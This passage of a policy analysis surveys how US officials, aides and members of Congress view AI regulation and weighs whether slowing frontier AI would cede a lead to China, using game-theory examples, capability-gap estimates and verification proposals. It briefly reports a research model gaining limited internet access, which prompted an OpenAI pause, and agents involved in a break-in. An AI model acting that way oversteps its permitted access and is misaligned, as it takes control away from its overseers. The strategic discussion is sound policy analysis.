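Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Their surveys are the best early evidence because CivicPulse, a survey organisation, drew random samples from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 per cent to 74 per cent after the release of ChatGPT. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the narrowing may be partly chance. Different officials answered each year, so the results do not show how many individuals changed their minds.

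Across 2022 and 2023 combined, 83 per cent of officials expected AI to bring more surveillance by 2050, 69 per cent more misinformation and 56 per cent a greater chance of war between great powers, while 62 per cent expected more innovation. None of these answers changed significantly between the two years. ChatGPT seems to have changed what officials wanted the government to do more than what they thought AI would bring.

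Unlike the other results, the share of respondents who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose, from 35 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2023. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers also used the question to measure the outcome of an experiment within the survey. Some published figures also need checking. Hatz and colleagues give the share of officials who expected worse mental health as 63 per cent in their summary but 49 per cent in their results.

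The officials endorsed regulation of AI, but just over half did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about it, and 57 per cent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

### Ohio in 2026

Newer polls of legislators are scarce and small. In Ohio, 40 of the state's 132 legislators responded to an anonymous six-question poll about AI on March 2, 2026. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. Only one respondent (3 per cent) thought people should avoid it.

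The percentages Axios gives for each party are consistent with a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. On that basis, 11 Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI, one wanted the states to do it and three were undecided. Ten Republicans preferred state regulation, seven preferred federal regulation and six were undecided. Two Republicans and no Democrats thought AI should go unregulated.

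Most Republicans in the poll therefore wanted regulation, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. Many preferred the states, which put them at odds with President Trump, who wanted federal rules to override state ones. State legislators have an interest in the outcome, because a federal override would take decisions away from them.

### What congressional aides want

Most congressional aides also favoured a combination of federal and state rules, with 57 per cent supporting it in a survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*. Another 37 per cent wanted federal regulation alone, 3 per cent wanted only state regulation, and 3 per cent wanted the president to regulate by executive order. Support for the combination was almost identical among Republican aides (57.5 per cent) and Democratic aides (57 per cent). Institute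 for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) publicised the result on February 3.

Neither account says how many of the roughly 12,000 aides took part. HillFaith reports that 77 per cent of Republican women favoured the mixture, but that could mean ten women out of 13. Both accounts call this popular option a "reasonable" combination. If the questionnaire used that word, it would have made the option harder to reject.

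Another CNCT survey, undated, asked whether government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86 per cent of aides chose government, including 96 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans. It also reports 88 per cent for aides over 30 and 94 per cent for younger ones. Both age groups can hardly exceed the overall figure, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. The broad finding that most Republican aides accept a role for government is more believable, because the local officials and the Ohio legislators gave similar answers.

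### What aides expected Congress to do

In April 2026, 11 per cent of senior congressional aides polled thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended in January 2027, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*. The figure was 5 per cent among Democratic aides and 18 per cent among Republicans. Of all the aides, 43 per cent expected a law to protect children online, and 48 per cent expected the farm bill to pass. Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides* reports that the public affairs firm LSG helped run the poll from April 6 to 24.

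The respondents ought to be good judges of what can pass. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 37 per cent were chiefs of staff and about half had worked in Congress for at least ten years. But that poll had only 85 respondents. If the April poll was about the same size, its 11 per cent represents about nine people.

The April question was about what aides expected to happen, so even one who badly wanted a strict AI law might well have answered that none was likely. Aides had been just as pessimistic in a 2024 edition of *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, when 13 per cent thought Congress was likely to regulate AI that year. Democrats, whose party then held the presidency, were slightly more hopeful, with 16 per cent against 11 per cent of Republicans. In November 2025, under Trump, 38 per cent of Republican aides but only 11 per cent of Democrats expected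 Congress to override state AI rules in 2026. Aides may expect more from Congress when their own party is in power.

The April poll also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the alarm in Congress that September. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI by mid-September. Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were drafting a safety bill, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to Semafor. But lawmakers still agreed on little about what the law should do, according to *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026). None of the three main frontier AI bills had become law by early December, so the aides' forecast has been correct so far.

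Aides' opinions are not a reliable guide to those of the members they work for. Punchbowl News headlined a survey of aides *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, although no lawmakers had answered it. The two groups may also differ considerably in their experience with AI. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and six in ten said they used AI every day. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that 27 per cent of them say AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports critics' complaints that many politicians do not use AI and so cannot grasp how fast it is changing.

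### Three attempts to grade Congress

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys, so three people have tried to work out their views from the public record.

| | January 2026 scoring | NOTUS, June 2026 | Amram, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Belief that AGI is a serious prospect, fear of existential risk, and focus on China | General attitude to AI | Whether statements take catastrophic risk seriously |
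| Whose views | Members serving at the time | Members serving at the time | Members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 |
| Who gave the first grade | GPT-4o, using research by Claude | A journalist | Claude |
| What people checked | Quotations, and a sample of the scores | Everything, with replies from 48 members | Nearly all senators, and the House less thoroughly |
| Main result | About 20 members take AGI seriously | Most Republicans positive, most Democrats critical | 42 senators and 120 House members take catastrophic risk seriously |

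In the January scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements about AI, collected quotations and wrote notes. GPT-4o then scored the member on AGI, existential risk and China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not bring up China when discussing AI, 50 meant China was one of several reasons for the member's position, and 100 meant it was the only reason. The process cost about $300.

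The analyst who ran the analysis checked every quotation in the published summary and many of the others, and found at least one small mistake. The analyst only spot-checked the scores, which looked reasonable, but warned that they were noisy. A wrong score is also harder to catch than a wrong quotation, because a reader can look up what a senator said but has to judge how worried the senator sounded.

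Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. These members may be indifferent or cautious, or the search may have missed their statements. About 20 members had spoken as if AGI were a serious prospect, and the analyst saw no party divide among them. The published list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders.

But the two sides drew different conclusions from that prospect. The analyst judged that 11 people on the list were clearly concerned about safety, and only two of them were Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Six other Republicans mostly worried about losing a race with China. Members of both parties brought up China when discussing AI, but the most conservative members were most likely to treat it as the only thing that mattered.

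Such labels can quickly go out of date. In January the analyst listed Senator Elissa Slotkin as taking AGI seriously but worrying mainly about China. In March she introduced the AI Guardrails Act to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI. She may have changed her mind, or the analyst's search may have missed concerns she already had.

The journalist Anusha Mathur sorted members of Congress herself for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. She found enough statements or bills to label 256 of them as positive, critical or mixed. Of those, nearly 70 per cent of Republicans were positive and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 per cent in either party received the opposite label. She often labelled members critical because they had sponsored safeguards, so the label covers support for regulating AI as well as dislike of it.

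Mathur then asked every member whether the label was right, which neither of the other graders reports doing. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Press officers for Democratic members called to say that "critical" was too simple, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category. Without those changes, nearly 70 per cent of Democrats would have been labelled critical. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands", but his reply to her also praised its "tremendous innovation", and she changed his label to mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its member was very positive.

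The corrections may have made the labels more accurate, or they may show what members wanted voters and donors to read. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". If so, a member may have been more candid in the original remark than in the correction.

The third scoring, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), gives members of Congress letter grades for their statements on catastrophic risk. Claude graded everyone first. Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few, but he had not been able to check the House as thoroughly. He counted an A or a B as taking the risk seriously, and 42 senators (42 per cent of the Senate) and 120 House members (28 per cent of the House) reached that level.

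The Senate count is more reliable than the House count. If Claude wrongly gave an A or a B to one in 20 of the House members who deserved a lower grade, and made no other mistakes, about 17 of the 120 members on the House list would be there in error. Claude could also have graded other members too low, which would offset some of these errors in the count, but only a human check would show how many.

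Amram hopes Congress will act on AI in 2027 and calls the Senate result encouraging, so he had some reason to read statements generously. He gave an A to Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who said frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today". The statement is strong, but in it Van Hollen did not mention extinction or say how likely a disaster is.

### Why 20 and 162 are not a trend

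The two language-model scorings counted different things, so they don't show that the number of worried members rose from about 20 to 162 in ten months. The first counted members who take AGI seriously, including several who mainly want to build it before China does. The second counted those who take catastrophic risk seriously, whether or not they believe in AGI. A senator who fears that terrorists will use today's chatbots to make a biological weapon could be in the second group and not the first.

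The graders also set different thresholds. The January analyst counted only a small group at the top of a scale, while Amram included everyone with a B or better. That difference alone could produce a rise between January and November, even if the people graded had not changed.

They also graded different groups of people. Amram counted members of the next Congress, which excludes current members who are retiring or lost their seats in November and includes newcomers. A newcomer who talked about AI during the campaign could raise the total without any sitting member changing position.

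Some of the increase is probably real. Dozens of members called for urgent action after Jacob Coxon's warning in September, and there were more statements to find by November than in January. To measure the change, someone would have to grade the same members twice by the same rules. The January analyst published the code, so running it again would cost another few hundred dollars. It would be better still to grade old and new statements together with the dates hidden, because a language model with information about 2026 events might rate a vague remark from 2026 as more alarmed than the same remark from 2025.

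### Where the parties differ

The gap between the parties depends on the question.

| Who | Opinion or label | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Local officials, 2023 | The government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |
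| Congressional aides, early 2026 | Combine federal and state rules | 57% | 57.5% |
| Congressional aides, undated | Government, not industry, should regulate AI | 96% | 77% |
| Ohio legislators, March 2026 | Regulate AI at federal or state level | 80% | 68% |
| Members of Congress, June 2026 | Generally critical of AI | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |

Democrats and Republicans hold similar views on whether AI carries serious risks. Hatz and colleagues found the same among local officials, with Republicans if anything slightly more pessimistic than Democrats about AI's effect on health and quality of life. The parties differ over how strictly the government should regulate AI, most of all in what members of Congress say and do in public.

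Polarisation since 2023 may explain that last result. In 2024, all 24 members of a bipartisan congressional AI task force endorsed its 85 recommendations, but Democrats told Mathur that such cooperation had largely ended. The setting probably matters too. The Ohio legislators answered anonymously in 2026, and their parties were only 12 points apart on whether to regulate AI. Forty people are too few to be sure, but members of Congress may well be further apart in public than in private.

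Jacobson and colleagues studied how the divide develops when legislators debate an actual bill. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept one to let the public inspect how it worked. The bill passed with support from both parties.

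In Illinois, by contrast, support for regulating AI in hiring became less bipartisan. In 2019 both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race to the state, though the amendment contained no penalties. It covered the same technology, but it also involved race and put a burden on business, and the parties already disagreed about both.

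Witnesses may also affect how legislators vote. In 2021 Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. Insurers opposed it, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped. This fits their survey, in which both parties ranked academics second among the people to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. But the second bill also restricted police and schools instead of private insurers, which alone could have won over some Republicans. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they can say less about why other bills failed.

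### Concern, regulation and extinction

Legislators can worry about AI without wanting new laws, and those who do want new laws may not fear extinction. Most of the policies that local officials supported dealt with ordinary problems. Eighty per cent wanted stricter data privacy rules and 76 per cent wanted retraining for people who might lose their jobs. Seventy-two per cent supported rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". That sounds closer to what AI risk advocates want, but an official could have agreed while thinking only of a biased hiring tool.

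The word "catastrophic" is similarly ambiguous. Cruz said the bill he was drafting with Klobuchar and Thune would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which are dangers from people who misuse AI. It is unclear from this statement whether he thinks AI could escape human control. A scoring system that rewards any serious mention of catastrophe would not distinguish him from Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence.

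Members who mention extinction do not always say how likely they think it is. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has argued that Congress should not ignore the possibility even if the chance is one in a thousand. The January analyst counted him among the members most concerned about safety, but his argument doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is, because both people who expect it and people who think it very unlikely could make the same argument.

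## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

An official can believe that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe and still oppose slowing it down. If the United States held back and China did not, Americans would face much of the same danger and China would have the better technology. Trump's advisers respond by speeding up development, while Sanders and Casar would rely on treaties and export controls. The better choice depends on how dangerous racing is, how bad it would be to come second, and what China would do.

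### Why rivals race

Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and both end up poorer and less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model like Mythos meets the second condition because it is useful to both attackers and defenders.

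The dilemma applies only if both states would leave each other alone if they felt safe. If one of them wants to dominate regardless, the other's restraint only helps it. Trump's order on AI "dominance" and Xi's call to "win superiority" give each government some reason to suspect that the other wants to dominate.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model. Each competitor has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. If it wins, *s* is its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone's payoff is 0.

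Suppose there are two teams, one is 0.3 ahead in capability, and both know it. A safe win is worth 1, and losing is worth nothing even if the winner is careful. The weaker team will cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than 0.3 without risking its lead, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team valued the leader's safe victory half as much as its own, it would have less reason to cut safety. The leader could then raise its safety to 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 per cent.

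A leader can use its lead to work on safety, and can be more careful when its rival is less bothered by losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when there are more competitors, or when competitors know more about one another's capabilities. A leader that discovers the gap is small has a reason to cut corners on safety.

### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B can each race to build more powerful AI or hold back. A state scores 10 points for leading, 5 for parity and 0 for falling behind. A catastrophe would take 100 points from each state, and each state that races adds *q* to the probability of a catastrophe. If *q* is 2 per cent, one racer lowers each state's expected score by 2 points, and two lower it by 4. The table shows A's expected scores, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

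| | *q* = 2%, falling behind worth 0 | *q* = 8%, falling behind worth 0 | *q* = 8%, falling behind worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A races | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Only B races | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −10 − 8 = −18 |
| Both race | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 16 = −11 | 5 − 16 = −11 |

At 2 per cent, A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 rather than 5) or races (1 rather than −2). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would get 5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses it to describe the case for racing, then argues against that case.

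If *q* is 8 per cent and falling behind is still worth 0, A does better by holding back whether B holds back (5 against 2) or races (−8 against −11), so A does not need to trust B. In this example, racing always adds 5 points to a state's payoff and subtracts 100 × *q*, so it stops being worthwhile when *q* passes 5 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

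An official who thinks a country would lose its independence if it fell behind might value that outcome at −10. At 8 per cent, A then does best to match B, holding back if B holds back (5 against 2) and racing if B races (−11 against −18). If *p* is the probability that B will hold back, holding back is worth 5*p* − 18(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 2*p* − 11(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above 70 per cent. Inspections that raised A's confidence that B would hold back from 60 to 80 per cent would lead it to hold back instead of race, even if its officials feared AI and China as much as before.

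The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. Someone who is thinking of extinction might count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. If they value falling behind at 0, they would stop racing once *q* passed 0.5 per cent.

### What the example leaves out

The results depend heavily on the assumption that each racer adds its own danger. Suppose instead that one racer is enough to create the full 8 per cent risk and a second adds nothing. If B races, A gets −8 by holding back and 5 − 8 = −3 by racing. A would then join the race however bad the catastrophe, because holding back would not make it any less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more complex model, in which fear of coming second makes players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

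The example also treats both racers as equally dangerous, which many racers would dispute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow down but not stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If a careful developer has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome and its rivals have a 60 per cent chance, it may do harm by dropping out. But every developer can use this argument to justify staying in the race, even though at most one of them can be the safest.

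Companies do most of the racing. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An agreement between the two governments would have to bind all of these companies. Even without China's cooperation, US law could remove part of the pressure to race, because an American company's closest competitor is usually American. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

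Finally, the two states choose only once, without seeing what the other does. Real governments watch each other for years, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. The example also ignores war, and the delay to medicines and other benefits if everyone slowed down.

### How far ahead the United States is

American models were ahead of Chinese ones in 2026, but estimates of the gap varied widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

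The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a 2025 mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. A company could also have trained its model for the public tests, but not for the unpublished one.

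Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a similar gap over a longer period. Since 2023, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14.

Comparisons of test scores make the race look much closer. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. A 3 per cent gap can still represent many months of work, because the best models have little room left to improve on easy tests.

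The gap also changes quickly. Park (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was three points behind the best American model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind by December 4. Newer American models may explain the difference, or Artificial Analysis may have revised the index.

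An official worried about cyberattacks may care more about a model's hacking ability than its general scores. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on hacking ability in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Three months later, Park reported that DeepSeek had come second in a different cybersecurity test. The Chinese developers may have caught up fast, or the second test may have been easier.

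### Whether the lead would survive a slowdown

All these figures describe the gap while American companies are going at full speed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that officials should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through chip smuggling, espionage and copying models by distillation.

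An American slowdown would slow China too if most Chinese progress came from copying, because there would be less to copy. If most of it were homegrown, China would keep going and might overtake the United States. The two writers think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Such measures could lengthen a lead that Americans then use to work on safety, but they would also give China another reason to distrust a proposal to slow down.

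Even a secure lead may be too short. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. On that view, the United States cannot gain enough time alone and needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking one. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

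In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is long enough for reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to restrain China. The claim about the lead is easier to defend than a claim that there is enough time to solve alignment, because some precautions, such as better security, take only weeks or months.

### Whether China would reciprocate, and how anyone would know

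When one country has shown restraint, its rival has sometimes reciprocated and sometimes cheated. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet leadership also wanted to cut its forces, which made it easier to reciprocate. But after President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme, which was easier to do because an illegal laboratory looked like a legal one.

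There is no comparable test with AI yet. Several company heads backed the slowdown that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Beijing rejected a slowdown, but the proposal came from American companies, and Washington had not offered to hold back as well. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent a misunderstanding but would not limit what anyone builds.

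Fudan University in Shanghai has published an account of one proposal for a conditional pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, and only if others could verify that they had. According to the account, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The account shows that Chinese academics are discussing the same problem, though it is not government policy.

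Verification would probably start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, so a government would struggle to hide one completely. But from outside, an inspector cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, that developers keep records of each training run, and that inspectors check the snapshots against the records. Governments would also have to track chip sales so nobody could build up a secret stock.

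This would be hard in China, where some developers use smuggled chips. Inspectors would also find small experiments and better algorithms much harder to detect than a giant training run. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Their work puts them in a good position to judge this, though some may want a rule that slows their competitors. If they are right, a government that needed 70 per cent confidence in its rival could not yet get it from inspections. Burnham's Manchester Compact, with its independent experts, might help develop these tools.

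### What the 2026 pauses cost

Two companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for China to do the same. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if the pause delayed all of OpenAI's work by 11 days, it would have cut an eight-month lead by less than 5 per cent.

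Anthropic's delay was longer, and no incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing all six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

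Lifland's estimate is far smaller. He calculates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the models they have and start the postponed training run with better methods. By this estimate, each week of delay sets those capabilities back by half a day or less. The delay therefore gives China little help and the rest of the world little extra time to prepare.

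A rule about how companies use new models might slow those companies more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The estimates below come from versions of the AI Futures Project's model and assume the wait applies throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work | Delay before superintelligence |
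|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

The superintelligence figures are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The others are from Lifland, who gives a single range for 60 to 90 days. All of the figures are uncertain, and none is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

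*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost the company little, or they may have been reacting to something else. Outsiders can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining a model and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If people in Anthropic's own city can't tell whether it has slowed down, Chinese officials have even less reason to take its word.

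### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain a rival without trusting it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt chaired the NSCAI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies. They argued that if a state came close to controlling superintelligence, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly tampering with the training, then launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Each state would know this, so none would try to dominate the others. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

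In the two-state example, sabotage makes racing less attractive. Suppose it brings a lone racer back to parity with probability *s*. At a *q* of 2 per cent, racing alone is then worth 10 − 5*s* − 2, which is less than the 5 from mutual restraint only if *s* is above 60 per cent. If B races alone, A can hold back and rely on sabotage, which is worth 5*s* − 2 to A. This is more than the 1 from joining the race only if *s* is, again, above 60 per cent. Sabotage therefore has to work most of the time, and this calculation leaves out the harm from any war it starts.

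Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects would deter it so reliably. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a missile launch is easy to see but a breakthrough inside a laboratory might not be, so a state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI improves gradually, so there may be no clear moment to strike, and that a company with several data centres and copies of its work might recover quickly.

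Supporters can reply that a state can be deterred without being certain it would be caught, and that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone makes it a doctrine. This is a good reason to agree in advance on what each side would treat as a provocation, but a weaker reason to rely on sabotage, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and an attack on a data centre could escalate.

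### What would change an official's mind

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how bad it would be to live in a world led by China. But several of the numbers in the example depend on things officials could observe.

| What an official might see | What it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A developer cannot stop its AI system from causing serious harm | Racing looks more dangerous | Towards restraint, even without China |
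| Tests predict dangerous behaviour reliably, and developers can correct it | Racing looks less dangerous | Towards speed |
| Chinese progress slows when American companies block distillation | The lead looks more durable | Towards slowing down at home |
| A Chinese company takes the lead using Chinese chips | Slowing down alone looks costlier | Towards a treaty, or a faster race |
| Inspectors find violations that a state has hidden as a trial | Cheating looks harder | Towards mutual restraint |
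| A supplier cuts off an allied country | Depending on the leader looks worse | Towards building domestic AI |

How officials interpret an event like the Hugging Face break-in depends partly on what they already believe about China. An official who thinks China could be persuaded to hold back might see the break-in as a reason to start talks, while one who is sure China would race anyway might see it as a reason to get defensive AI first. Because the two could agree on how dangerous the agents were and still disagree about China, a successful trial of inspections would do more to bring them together than another break-in.
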